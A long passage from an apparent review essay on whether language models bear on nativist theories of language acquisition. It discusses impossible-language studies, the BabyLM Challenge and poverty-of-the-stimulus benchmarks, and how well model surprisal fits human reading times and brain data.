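An "impossible" language breaks rules that, according to nativists, all human languages obey. It might, for example, place a grammatical marker three words after each verb, regardless of sentence structure.

Bowers and Jeff Mitchell argue in their commentary, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, that the models need so much data for the same reason that they can learn impossible languages. In Chomsky's account, innate constraints on grammar rule out impossible languages and help children learn real ones quickly by leaving fewer options. A learner without these constraints should be slow to learn real languages and no slower to learn impossible ones. Bowers and colleagues had already made this connection in a passage quoted in *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language* (2023). They took training that "far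 exceeds any human experience" as a sign that networks lack biases that help with natural languages and hinder the learning of unstructured ones.

The first experimental evidence came from Mitchell and Bowers, who in 2020 trained recurrent networks on altered text, including text with reversed word order, repeated words or randomly shuffled sentences. The networks could still learn to match verbs to their subjects. Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, responded in 2024 by training GPT-2 models on English and on various altered versions of it. They measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 50 equally likely words. Perplexity was lowest for ordinary English and highest for randomly shuffled sentences. Shuffling by a fixed scheme, or only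 within small groups of words, produced intermediate perplexities.

Bowers and Mitchell think this evidence is weak. Random shuffling leaves no word order to learn, so any learner would do badly. Another difficult version used one fixed order for sentences of five words, a different one for sentences of six, and so on, so learning it amounts to learning many languages at once. The models learned several other versions almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every version was harder than English. Both sides can be right, because Futrell and Mahowald are asking whether there is any difference, while Bowers and Mitchell are asking whether it is large enough to resemble the human one.

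Ziv and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small Transformer and Wikipedia text in up to four languages (English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew). Reversing each sentence from a random point onwards made English, Italian and Russian slightly harder for the model to learn. This partly contradicts Bowers and Mitchell, who cite the study as showing that models learn partly reversed languages without trouble. Other results support them, since fully reversed Italian was easier to learn than ordinary Italian, and swapping the first and third words of each sentence made all four languages easier.

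In the same experiment, some altered versions of Italian, Russian and Hebrew were easier to predict than ordinary English. That comparison is less reliable because the researchers replaced every word outside each language's 50,000 most frequent with a single "unknown" marker. Languages with many word forms, such as Russian, probably have more of these markers, which would make their text easier to predict whatever its grammar. Comparing a language with its own altered version avoids this problem.

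It is also uncertain whether people fail where models succeed. Both sides cite a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues. According to Futrell and Mahowald, participants learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real language. Bolhuis and colleagues emphasise that a network of brain regions including Broca's area, which is important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules. If both accounts are right, people can learn such rules but may do so in a different way from how they learn real ones. Comparing learning speed alone would not reveal that difference.

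Together, the results give some support to Bowers's view that models have different biases from people. But neither the results nor the models' need for data shows that the missing biases are specific to language. Bowers and Mitchell themselves mention a recent attempt to build something like a universal grammar into language models, which did little to reduce the amount of data they needed. The researchers may have built in the wrong biases, or the models may need so much data because they lack something other than grammar.

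A model that learns impossible languages can still be used in the learnability argument. That argument needs a learner without the bias in question, so networks are more suitable for it if they lack human biases, as Warstadt and Bowman point out. If such a network learned a rule from a child's input, the result would be more impressive. The evidence on impossible languages counts mainly against the more ambitious claim that the models learn as people do.

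### Eight models and three constructions

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, identify a long-standing weakness in the nativist argument. It is very hard to work out what a learner would be justified in concluding from a given body of sentences, and neural networks offer a way to find out. In a later study with Imry Ziv, they use this method to test what they call the Proxy View. On this view, current language models are poor theories of human language, but their performance indicates how well a better theory would do, one with weaker linguistic biases than generative linguists propose.

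Ziv and colleagues tested eight models on three constructions: the that-trace effect, across-the-board movement and parasitic gaps. In across-the-board movement, a question phrase belongs to both of two joined clauses. In "Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday?", "which boy" is the object of both verbs. Giving the second verb its own object, as in "loved Ann yesterday", makes the sentence ungrammatical. An example of a parasitic gap is "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", where "who" is both the person John is talking to and the person who will be annoyed. Changing "annoy soon" to "annoy you soon" makes this sentence ungrammatical.

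For each construction, the researchers drew five samples of 10,000 sentence pairs. They compared the probabilities a model assigned to the words where the two versions diverge, such as "yesterday" and "Ann". A higher probability for the grammatical word counted as a success, however small the difference.

| Model | Training tokens | Human equivalent | More probable version in most pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
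| Recurrent network, transcripts of talk with children | 8.6 million | 10 months | Ungrammatical |
| Transformer, same transcripts | 8.6 million | 10 months | Ungrammatical |
| BabyLM, small | 10 million | 1 year | Ungrammatical |
| Transformer, Wikipedia | 90 million | 8 years | Ungrammatical |
| BabyLM, large | 100 million | 9 years | Ungrammatical |
| BERT | 3.5 billion | 320 years | Ungrammatical |
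| GPT-2 | 8 billion | 730 years | Ungrammatical |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 9 trillion | 821,250 years | Grammatical |

The pattern was the same for all three constructions. Five models failed on roughly human-sized data, BERT and GPT-2 failed on centuries' worth of text, and Llama succeeded, but also on more data than a human receives. Ziv and colleagues included BERT and GPT-2 to address the view that language models learn in roughly the right way but inefficiently, and Llama to check whether current designs can approximate the constructions at all. They conclude that the models do not support the Proxy View for these constructions. The result that would count against nativism is success on a child's quantity of text, and no model achieved it.

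Llama was trained on more than a thousand times as much text as GPT-2, so the results don't show how much data a model needs to learn the constructions. Llama is also newer and larger, and some of the improvement may come from its design. Its training data may even include linguistics papers that discuss such sentences, a possibility the researchers raise for ChatGPT.

The test may also be harder than it looks. After "annoy", an object such as "you" is far more common than "soon", because "annoy" nearly always has an object. A model could learn that an earlier "who" makes a missing object more likely and still give an object the higher probability. Futrell and Mahowald describe a design for subject–verb agreement that crosses two factors to cancel out the effect of word frequency. A similar design for parasitic gaps would measure how much adding "who" raises the probability of a missing object.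 The seven failures therefore show that the models don't predict the grammatical word in these contexts, but they are weaker evidence that the models have learned nothing about the constructions.

### Large models as stand-ins for a more efficient learner

A defender of large models can accept all of this and treat their need for data as an engineering fault. They can argue that an internet-scale model shows what a learner without innate grammar can achieve, and that someone will eventually build a version that achieves it with a child's input. This defence has some historical support. Futrell and Mahowald warn against assuming that the limits of today's models are permanent, which they call the "As Good As It Gets" assumption.

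Warstadt and Bowman's definition of an innate advantage helps show what the defence takes for granted. They imagine all the learning environments a learner might typically meet, each with a probability, and add up the probabilities of those from which the learner would reach an acceptable grammar:

innate advantage of learner L = Σ P(e), summed over the environments e in which L reaches an acceptable grammar

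A learner that succeeds in three of ten equally likely environments has an innate advantage of 0.3. Nobody can measure this for a person, but the definition makes the comparison between children and models precise. If every environment contains only as much language as a child hears, a model that needs billions of words to acquire a construction has an innate advantage close to 0 for that construction. If nearly all children acquire it, theirs is close to 1. Children would therefore need a much larger innate advantage than the model that stands in for them.

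That larger advantage could consist only of general abilities or include knowledge of grammar, as could the head start that evolution may have given children. The large model's success can't show which, because the model used extra text instead of the extra advantage. The defence is stronger if the efficient learner would make up the difference with experience that text-only models lack, such as sight or conversation, but it would still require evidence that such experience reduces the amount of text needed.

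Ziv and colleagues add that supporters of the Proxy View rarely specify the better theory, so it can't be compared with its generative rivals. Evidence also suggests that children and models differ in more than speed. Frank compared how children and models improve as they receive more language. Children's word learning accelerates, so they use their input increasingly efficiently, while models get constant proportional returns on additional data, even when they train on child-directed speech. If models simply learned more slowly than children, they should show the same curve stretched over more words. An efficient learner with a different curve is still possible, but the large model's performance is then a poorer guide to what that learner would do.

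Large models remain useful for deciding what to test next. Llama's success suggests that a Transformer can represent enough of these three constructions to predict the right word, so a limit on what Transformers can represent probably doesn't explain why the smaller ones failed. Researchers can look for changes that reduce the amount of text required and check whether those changes build in grammatical knowledge. A resulting model that succeeded with a child's input and without such knowledge would support the learnability argument directly, and the argument would no longer have to rely on the large model.

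## What language models learn from a child's quantity of text

Most experiments with child-scale models, which are trained on no more language than a child encounters, now come from the BabyLM Challenge. The best entries have scored within a few points of people on a standard grammar test. Child-scale models do much worse on some of the constructions that nativists cite. Training on more text of this kind has not improved their performance on one of the most important of these, the English yes/no question.

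### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, limits training text to 100 million words in its larger track and 10 million in its smaller one. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) derives the larger limit from recordings suggesting that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, which the organisers rounded up. The smaller limit corresponds to what a child hears in the first two to five years. Entrants may change almost everything else, including the network's design, its training objective and the order of the text.

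The organisers supply a corpus, and since 2024 entrants have been free to replace it with text of their own. The 100-million-word version has changed considerably:

| Source (millions of words) | 2023 | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed talk with children (CHILDES) | 4 | 29 | 28 |
| Other transcribed conversation | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Film and television subtitles | 31 | 20 | 22 |
| Educational video subtitles | 10 | 0 | 0 |
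| Children's stories and other books | 18 | 26 | 26 |
| Wikipedia, mostly in simple English | 25 | 15 | 15 |

CHILDES is an archive of researchers' transcripts of conversations with children. For the second edition, Mueller and colleagues used all of its English transcripts, including what the children said. The 2026 corpus is a cleaned version. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had found more toxic and hateful sentences, some of them racist or sexualised, in the earlier corpus than in BERT's training data.

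Since 2025, entrants to the BabyLM Challenge may show a model at most 100 million words on the smaller track and a billion on the larger, counting repeats, which usually allows ten passes through the data. One 2024 entry had made 72 passes. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) justifies the limit on the grounds that dozens or hundreds of repetitions are implausible for a child and favour research groups with more computers. Entrants must also save copies of the model during training, so that researchers can compare its progress with children's.

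The fourth edition, in 2026, added a track in which entrants divide 100 million words between English, Dutch and Chinese. A separate competition, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), drew 18 teams. In early September, the model with the highest overall score on the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word English track came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that reads the literature, designs methods and runs experiments itself. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report results for this model and its nearest competitors in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*.

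### How minimal-pair tests work

The challenge's main grammar test is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, which a program generated from templates, and covers 12 areas of English grammar. Bazin and colleagues give this example:

- Mary likes her bike.
- Mary like her bike.

The test program gives the model each sentence and adds up the surprisals of its words. The sentence with the lower total is more probable, and the model gets the pair right if that sentence is the grammatical one. Suppose that after "Mary" a model gives "likes" a probability of 1 in 50 and "like" a probability of 1 in 400. Their surprisals are 5.6 and 8.6 bits, so the grammatical sentence's total is 3 bits lower at that point. It stays lower unless "her bike" is much more surprising after "likes" than after "like". For a masked model, the program hides each word in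 turn and adds up the surprisals of the hidden words.

A model that guesses scores 50 per cent, and a model that narrowly favours the expected sentence gets the same credit as one that strongly favours it. For comparison, 20 paid volunteers each judged five pairs from every set. Individuals chose the expected sentence about 89 per cent of the time, and their pooled judgements were right 96 per cent of the time. Some researchers think the format overstates models' ability, because people can tell that "Mary like her bike" is wrong without seeing the alternative.

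### How close the best models come to people

GPT-BERT had the highest BLiMP scores in the challenge's 2024 edition and won both text tracks. It scored 81.2 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86.1 per cent after training on 100 million, the latter 2.5 points below the individual human score. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word, like GPT, and to fill in hidden words, like BERT. GPT-2, which only predicts the next word, scored 66 and 75 per cent when trained on the organisers' corpus.

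Better training methods probably explain part of GPT-BERT's lead, but its data also differed. Only a third of its text came from the organisers' corpus. Another third came from educational web pages, and the rest from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style passages and stories written by a large language model. GPT-BERT was trained on a child's quantity of words, but the model that wrote the Cosmopedia text was trained on vastly more. This is a case of borrowed pretraining, in which internet-scale training enters a child-scale experiment through a ready-made component or synthetic data.

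GPT-BERT also predates the limit on repetition. Yang, Zhu and colleagues list the ten leading 10-million-word entries for September 2026. The best BLiMP score among them was 73.1 per cent, eight points below GPT-BERT's in 2024. The limit may explain some of the drop, but the organisers also rewrote the testing software in 2025, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

A BLiMP score near the human one is also less impressive than it sounds. In 2024, the version of GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words outscored the Llama model that the organisers included as a benchmark for internet-scale training. If a model trained on trillions of words can score lower than one trained on 10 million, BLiMP can't measure most of what the larger model has learned. It is more useful for comparing small models with each other than for judging how close any of them is to an adult.

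### Constructions from the poverty of the stimulus debate

Most of BLiMP covers grammar for which any large sample of English has plenty of examples. The poverty of the stimulus argument is about constructions for which children hear very few. Yang and colleagues therefore built PoSH-Bench, which has 4,500 minimal pairs on four such constructions:

- **Yes/no questions.** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is grammatical, and "Did the man who read the book will leave?" is not.
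- **Islands.** These are parts of a sentence that a question word can't move out of. English allows "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- **Binding.** In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word has to refer to the girl, so "himself" is wrong.
- **"Wanna".** "When do you wanna laugh?" is fine, but "Who do you want to laugh?" can't be shortened to "Who do you wanna laugh?"

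Yang and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's architecture on corpora of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller corpora was transcribed speech. They also made versions of these corpora without the sentences that directly demonstrate the rules, so that a network could learn those rules only from indirect evidence. For comparison, they trained a much simpler model that predicts each word from the previous four by counting word sequences.

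| Accuracy (%) | Word-sequence counts, 10 million words | GPT-2 design, 10 million words | GPT-2 design, 100 million words | Original GPT-2, billions of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 60.7 | 55.7 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Islands | 58.3 | 68.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Binding | 45.3 | 52.8 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 77.4 | 77.7 | 92.1 | 43.6 |
| Average | 60.4 | 63.6 | 74.7 | 73.7 |

The 10-million-word models in the table had no direct evidence but still scored above chance on all four constructions, averaging about 64 per cent (Bazin and colleagues cite 65). Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned structural regularities from indirect evidence alone.

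The simple word-sequence model makes this conclusion doubtful for 10 million words. It cannot represent clauses, yet its average score was only three points below the network's, and it did better on yes/no questions. A score modestly above 50 per cent can evidently come from knowing which words tend to occur together. Scores on the "wanna" pairs are especially likely to reflect this knowledge, because one sentence begins with "When" and the other with "Who", and the more common opening has an advantage whatever follows.

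The results at 100 million words are stronger evidence of learning. The network's scores rose by 13 points on islands and 20 points on binding, while the word-sequence model stayed at 64 per cent on islands and below chance on binding. But 100 million words is more than a child hears by the age when these abilities appear. In the experiments Yang and colleagues cite, children's accuracy on binding rose from 57.5 per cent at around age four to 89.4 per cent at about six. The network reached only 73 per cent with more language than a six-year-old has heard.

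Scores on yes/no questions stayed close to chance at every size, and adding the direct evidence back made almost no difference. In Crain and Nakayama's experiment, children under about four and a half got 38 per cent of such questions right, and older children got 80 per cent. These percentages aren't comparable with the network's, because the children had to produce the questions instead of choosing between two. But children improved greatly within a year or two, while the network did not improve with ten times as much text. The original GPT-2, which has the same design as the larger networks in the experiment, reached 79 per cent after training on billions of words.

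In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues had already trained a Transformer and a recurrent network on 9.6 million words, all from CHILDES, and tested how the models turned statements into yes/no questions. The test sentences contained two different auxiliary verbs, as in "The dog that can bark is hungry", so a question beginning with "Is" followed the structural rule and one beginning with "Can" followed the linear rule.

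In their review, Bazin and colleagues report that the Transformer favoured the auxiliary that fits the structural rule in 26 per cent of cases, and the recurrent network did so in 15 per cent. Both models therefore mostly followed the linear rule. Bazin and colleagues write in one passage that the models preferred the structural rule, but their scores and later discussion contradict this. Yang and colleagues also list the experiment as a failure. Networks have since learned the structural rule in other experiments, but most of those used artificial sentences instead of real speech to children.

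A test in the 2023 challenge showed a similar tendency with other rules. Researchers gave each model sentences whose labels fit both a grammatical rule, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and a superficial one, such as whether "the" comes before "a". They then checked which rule the model applied to sentences where the two disagreed. On a scale from −1 (always superficial) to 1 (always grammatical), that year's winner scored 0.10 after training on 100 million words and −0.01 after 10 million. Most entries had negative scores. Child-scale models can thus learn a good deal of grammar and still tend to apply a superficial rule when the evidence fits both, as in the poverty of the stimulus argument.

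### Abilities that need more text

*When do you need billions of words of pretraining data?* (Yian Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that 10 to 100 million words were enough for models to represent most of the grammatical and semantic features tested, but that commonsense knowledge took far more. Bazin and colleagues report that these models scored 59 per cent on BLiMP with 1 million words, 73 per cent with 10 million and 80 per cent with 100 million, so the first tenfold increase in text added 14 percentage points and the second added 7.

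Later work has largely confirmed this division. In 2024, the challenge's organisers added a test in which a model must use basic knowledge of objects, people and space to tell which sentence fits a described situation. Most entries scored near the chance level of 50 per cent, and the best, trained on 100 million words, reached 58.4 per cent. Several teams first reported 60 to 70 per cent, but those scores were largely due to how the software handled ties. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the corpus may not contain the knowledge, or that current networks may learn grammar more easily than facts about the world.

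Some abilities appear only after a delay. Psychologists test whether children have learned a rule rather than a list of words by asking them to inflect invented words. Charpentier and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, comparing the past tenses the models favoured for invented verbs with those people chose. The models made no progress over the first 10 to 50 million words of training and then began to improve. The researchers suggest that the models may have been memorising verbs before they found the general pattern.

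Charpentier and colleagues also found that child-scale models, unlike large ones, can't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for this ability developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Models trained on 100 million words are also much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary expectations of conversation, such as being relevant or saying enough.

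Bazin and colleagues go further, claiming that on tasks where models do badly with 10 million words, they don't improve much with 100 million. This is true of yes/no questions, but binding is a clear exception, since the network in Yang and colleagues' experiment went from near chance to 73 per cent.

Constructions, which are patterns that carry a meaning of their own, provide more positive evidence. "She was so tired that she fell asleep" and "She was so certain that she had won" look alike, but only the first means that one thing caused the other. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) tested eight masked models from the 2024 challenge, four from each track, and found that they had learned a wide range of constructions, including some that are hard to tell apart by their surface form. The models that represented constructions better also tended to score higher in the challenge.

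This is good evidence that a child's quantity of text contains enough information to learn many patterns that are less regular than subject–verb agreement. That is somewhat encouraging for usage-based theorists, who think grammar consists largely of such patterns. It is weaker evidence about how children learn these patterns, because the models could use the words on both sides of a gap, and they included GPT-BERT, whose training used synthetic text and many epochs.

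### Giving the models a head start

If children succeed with less text because they start with useful biases, adding such biases to a network should help. Yang and colleagues tried three, using 10 million words:

- They trained a network on strings of nested brackets before it saw any English, to encourage it to look for structure within structure.
- They used the output of a grammar-analysis program to steer how much each word's prediction drew on the other words.
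- They made the network concentrate on recent words at first and gradually relaxed this, in imitation of a young child's limited memory.

The second method, which comes closest to building in grammar, gave the best results on BLiMP and two similar tests, followed by the memory limit. On PoSH-Bench the benefits were smaller and less consistent. Grammatical analysis helped with binding and yes/no questions but not with islands, which improved when brackets were combined with the memory limit. None of the methods closed the gap with children. A nativist could reply that these were the wrong biases, or crude versions of the right ones, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other implementations might work better.

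General structure seems to help even less. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, first trained networks on piano music, artificial grammars, protein sequences or the output of simple mathematical rules, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. After the best of these preparations, a network needed about 60 per cent as many tokens as an unprepared one to predict text equally well, counting the tokens used in the preparation. However, its scores on grammar and comprehension tests did not reliably improve. Preparing the network with English Wikipedia worked much better than preparing it with any of the non-linguistic material.

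Many entrants in the challenge have ordered their training text from simple to complex, roughly as a child's input is ordered, but Mueller and colleagues found no benefit on average. Entries that built in linguistic biases scored about seven points lower than others in the organisers' statistical analysis. The changes that helped were to the training objective, the network's design and the choice of text.

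### The effect of child-directed speech

The training text did not generally favour speech to children. Bazin and colleagues found that only about 10 per cent of GPT-BERT's training text was child-directed speech, and that the 2025 winner on the 10-million-word track used none. Researchers disagree on how much to include. The experiments in the review range from training only on CHILDES to training only on Wikipedia, and the proportion in Yang and colleagues' corpora falls from 40 per cent at 10 million words to 18 per cent at 50 million. The amount varies partly because few transcripts exist and partly because researchers are uncertain about children's input, including how much weight to give to overheard conversation, television and books.

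In 2025, Francesca Padovani and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks on 4.3 million words of either CHILDES or Wikipedia. Both networks scored 61 per cent on BLiMP and 61 per cent on Zorro, a similar test that uses only words common in speech to children. Unfamiliar vocabulary therefore can't explain why the network trained on CHILDES did no better.

Yang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. With 10 million words, their mixture of speech and simple writing produced an average of 63.6 per cent on PoSH-Bench, compared with 50.1 per cent for Wikipedia. Most of that difference comes from "wanna", which hardly ever appears in Wikipedia. Averaging only the other three constructions gives:

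| Words of training text | Speech and simple writing (%) | Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| 30 million | 61.4 | 66.1 |
| 50 million | 63.7 | 65.4 |
| 100 million | 68.8 | 66.2 |

Neither child-oriented text nor Wikipedia has a consistent advantage. Yang and colleagues write that the child-oriented mixture helped with yes/no questions too, but in their results, models trained on Wikipedia are four to nine points more accurate on these questions at every size. Wikipedia's longer sentences may provide more examples of clauses inside clauses. On this evidence, Bazin and colleagues are right that child-directed speech has no general benefit for grammar in these models.

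### Whether models and infants compute differently

Bazin and colleagues argue that if a language model accurately modeled how an infant learns grammar, training it on the kind of input infants receive should affect how well it learns, but this input has no clear effect. Speech to children may be just as informative as adult text, and children may have different biases from the models. Or children may respond to something that the models can't, such as whether the speaker is their caretaker. Bazin and colleagues conclude that infants and models are computationally distinct in either case.

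The argument assumes that children would learn grammar less well from another mixture of language. Nobody has established this, and researchers can't control what a child hears for years to test it. Natural variation suggests that children, like the models, may be fairly insensitive to the mixture. Tseltal children hear about a third as much directed speech as North American children and still start combining words at the usual age. Much of the evidence that directed speech matters more than overheard speech concerns vocabulary, which BLiMP doesn't measure. If children's grammar develops equally well across a wide range of mixtures, the models resemble children in their insensitivity to the mixture.

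Bazin and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They mention the Tsimane, whose children hear little directed speech, and reply that children's input is still speech, so at least the proportion of transcribed speech should matter. But this reply has the same problem, because there is no comparison group of children who learned their first language from written prose.

Transcripts also omit cues that may help infants learn. Infants may learn more from a parent than from a stranger's conversation because the parent looks at the cup while saying "cup", and speaks slowly with exaggerated intonation. A transcript contains neither the look nor the intonation, so even a network that learned exactly as an infant does might do equally well when trained on CHILDES or Wikipedia. Equal scores therefore can't show that the network learns differently from an infant.

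The scores may also hide real effects. At 61 per cent, Padovani and colleagues' networks were only 11 points above chance, which leaves little room for one kind of text to score higher than another. Some features of speech to children do affect models' scores. Parents often say the same thing several ways in a row, as in "Put it in the box. In the box. Can you put it in?" One team in the 2024 challenge had GPT-4 write such rephrasings and found that varying their share of the training data could improve scores, although the pattern was unclear.

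Bazin and colleagues' conclusion may still be correct, but learning curves are better evidence for it. Children become much better at yes/no questions between the ages of three and six, while networks of GPT-2's design stay near chance as their training text, which is largely child-appropriate, grows from 10 to 100 million words. Frank's finding that word learning accelerates in children but not in models also supports the conclusion. But the children in these comparisons could see, hear and talk to people, while the networks had only text, so some of the difference may come from the input rather than the learner.

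## Whether more training data makes a model more like an adult reader or listener

Adults have heard and read far more language than children, so a model of an adult reader can reasonably train on more text than a child-scale model. But more text doesn't always make it a better model. As a network trains, its surprisals predict adults' reading times increasingly well until it has processed about two billion tokens, and then increasingly badly. In brain recordings, the fit to some responses keeps improving as training continues, while the fit to others levels off.

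### How researchers compare models with adults

Reading times come from two kinds of experiment. In self-paced reading, each key press reveals the next word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye-tracking, a camera records where people look and for how long. Researchers then use a language model to calculate the surprisal of every word in the same text.

Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, use the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". Suppose a small model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1 in 4,096 and a large model gives it 1 in 2:

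small model: −log₂(1/4,096) = 12 bits

large model: −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit

If people take 4 milliseconds longer for each bit of surprisal, the small model predicts an extra 48 milliseconds on "Tupelo" and the large model an extra 4. Someone who doesn't know where Presley was born will probably slow down, as the small model predicts.

Researchers estimate the number of milliseconds per bit from the data, using a regression, which is a formula that predicts reading time from several properties of a word. They first fit the regression with basic properties such as the word's length and its position in the sentence, then add surprisal and measure the improvement:

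improvement = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without surprisal

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the regression assigns to people's actual reading times. A bigger improvement means the model's surprisals explain more of the variation in reading times that length and position don't.

Researchers can also compare a network with brain recordings by using its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each word. They fit a regression that predicts brain activity from the activations for most of the sentences, then test it on the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured activity is often called a brain score. Surprisal is one number per word, while one layer of a small GPT-2 has 768 activations per word, so a regression on activations has many more ways to fit the data. A good brain score shows that the network contains information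 related to brain activity, but not that the network uses this information as the brain does.

### Where the fit to reading times peaks

For years, models that were better at predicting text were also better at predicting reading times. According to Oh and Linzen, this relationship reversed around 2022, when researchers turned to larger Transformers trained on much more text. Because model size and training data had both grown, it was unclear which had caused the reversal.

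Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, separated the effects of model size and training data by using Pythia, a family of eight models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. All eight trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, and their developers saved copies throughout training. Oh and Schuler tested these copies against the self-paced reading times of 181 people, who read ten stories, and the eye movements of ten people, who read 67 newspaper editorials. On both datasets, most of the models fitted best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. At that point, model size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, every increase in size made the fit worse.

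The developers saved copies at 512, 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so the true peak could be anywhere between about 1.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. That is roughly two to eight times the 400 million words that a well-read 20-year-old may have encountered. The best-fitting models were therefore trained on more text than such a person encounters, but the gap is much smaller than for the fully trained models.

Oh and Schuler also trained some smaller networks. The fit of the smallest levelled off instead of declining, but it was worse than that of somewhat larger networks. A very small network can't become too good at predicting text, but it also can't learn enough about English to match human expectations.

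They attribute the decline to the large amounts of text that allow a model to predict rare words that people can't. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022), Oh and Schuler had already linked the problem to nouns and adjectives, especially names. Larger models gave these words lower surprisals and so underestimated how long people took to read them. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) adds that larger models overestimate reading times for function words such as "the" and "of".

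Another possible explanation was that the large models had memorised the test passages, many of which are available online. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, tested this by training three networks on about 21 billion tokens that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any of the passages. The larger networks still fitted all five sets of reading times worse. When they also trained the networks on the test passages, the fit worsened more steeply with size. Memorisation can therefore exaggerate the effect but does not cause it.

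### Other explanations for the decline

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, think reading times depend mainly on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. Their argument starts from the short time people spend on each word, usually less than 250 milliseconds, some of which the eyes need to prepare the next movement. They estimate that the brain has at most 450 milliseconds between first seeing one word and starting to plan the eye movement away from the next. That is probably too little time to work out the full meaning of the preceding text, but enough to recognise a familiar pair of words.

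They counted how often single words and short word sequences occurred in six collections of text, which ranged from billions to trillions of tokens. They then compared these frequencies with the eye movements of 470 people reading 55 short passages. The frequencies of single words and word pairs correlated most strongly with reading times, and larger collections made them, if anything, slightly better predictors. So a huge amount of text need not harm the fit to reading times, and the harm may come instead from the more complex patterns that a Transformer learns from it.

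Michaelov and Levy also examined saved copies of three families of models. The more closely a copy's surprisals followed word-pair statistics, the better they predicted reading times. The correlation between the two was 0.97 to 0.99 for the time people spent on a word at first reading. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because anything else that rises and falls at the same points in training would also correlate strongly. But it fits the earlier result, since Pythia's resemblance to word-pair statistics peaks around two billion tokens.

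Oh and Linzen consider such statistics too limited to model human prediction, because people also use more distant words. They think the models' memory is part of the problem. A Transformer can retrieve a name from thousands of words earlier, while people forget much of what they have read. Several teams have improved the fit to reading times by giving models only a few recent words or by making them give those words more weight. The amount of training still matters, because Transformers learn to copy from earlier text only after considerable training.

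*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion that large models are cognitively implausible. A Transformer processes text in a series of layers, and researchers normally use the prediction from the last one. Kuribayashi and colleagues took predictions from earlier layers and found that those of large models fitted human data at least as well as small models did. This is good evidence that large models still contain human-like expectations. However, larger models usually have more layers, which gives them an advantage if researchers choose the best layer after seeing the human data.

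The best layer also depends on what researchers measure. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, found that activations from early layers predicted how long readers first looked at a word better than surprisal did, while surprisal better predicted the total time they spent on it. The results varied considerably between languages.

Surprisal may not explain some aspects of reading, however a model is trained. "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion" first appears to mean that the hiker found a dog, so people often have trouble at "was". Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded 368 people reading difficult sentences, including some of this kind, and compared them with 409 sets of surprisals from a wide range of models. Surprisal largely accounted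 for the extra time when people read straight on, but none of the 409 sets accounted for how often people went back or how long they spent rereading. A better choice of training data is therefore unlikely to solve this problem by itself.

### Predicting brain responses

The N400 is an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is stronger when the word is unexpected. Michaelov and Bergen (2026), in *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, used Pythia models to predict N400 data from nine earlier studies and reading times from four data sets. They confirmed that the fit to reading times peaks at two billion training tokens. The fit to the N400 was poor and flat over the first two billion tokens, then improved with further training and with larger models.

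Michaelov and Bergen suggest that reading times reflect surface statistics, while the N400 depends more on meaning, which models learn later in training. If so, no single amount of text makes a model most like an adult on both measures. In *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) found that, despite the better fit to the N400, surprisal accounted for only part of the effect, and that simple associations between words distorted surprisal, particularly in smaller models.

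Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity by several seconds. Lin and Schuler reported in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) that surprisal from larger models fits fMRI data worse, as it does reading times. Studies that use model activations instead of surprisal have found a different pattern.

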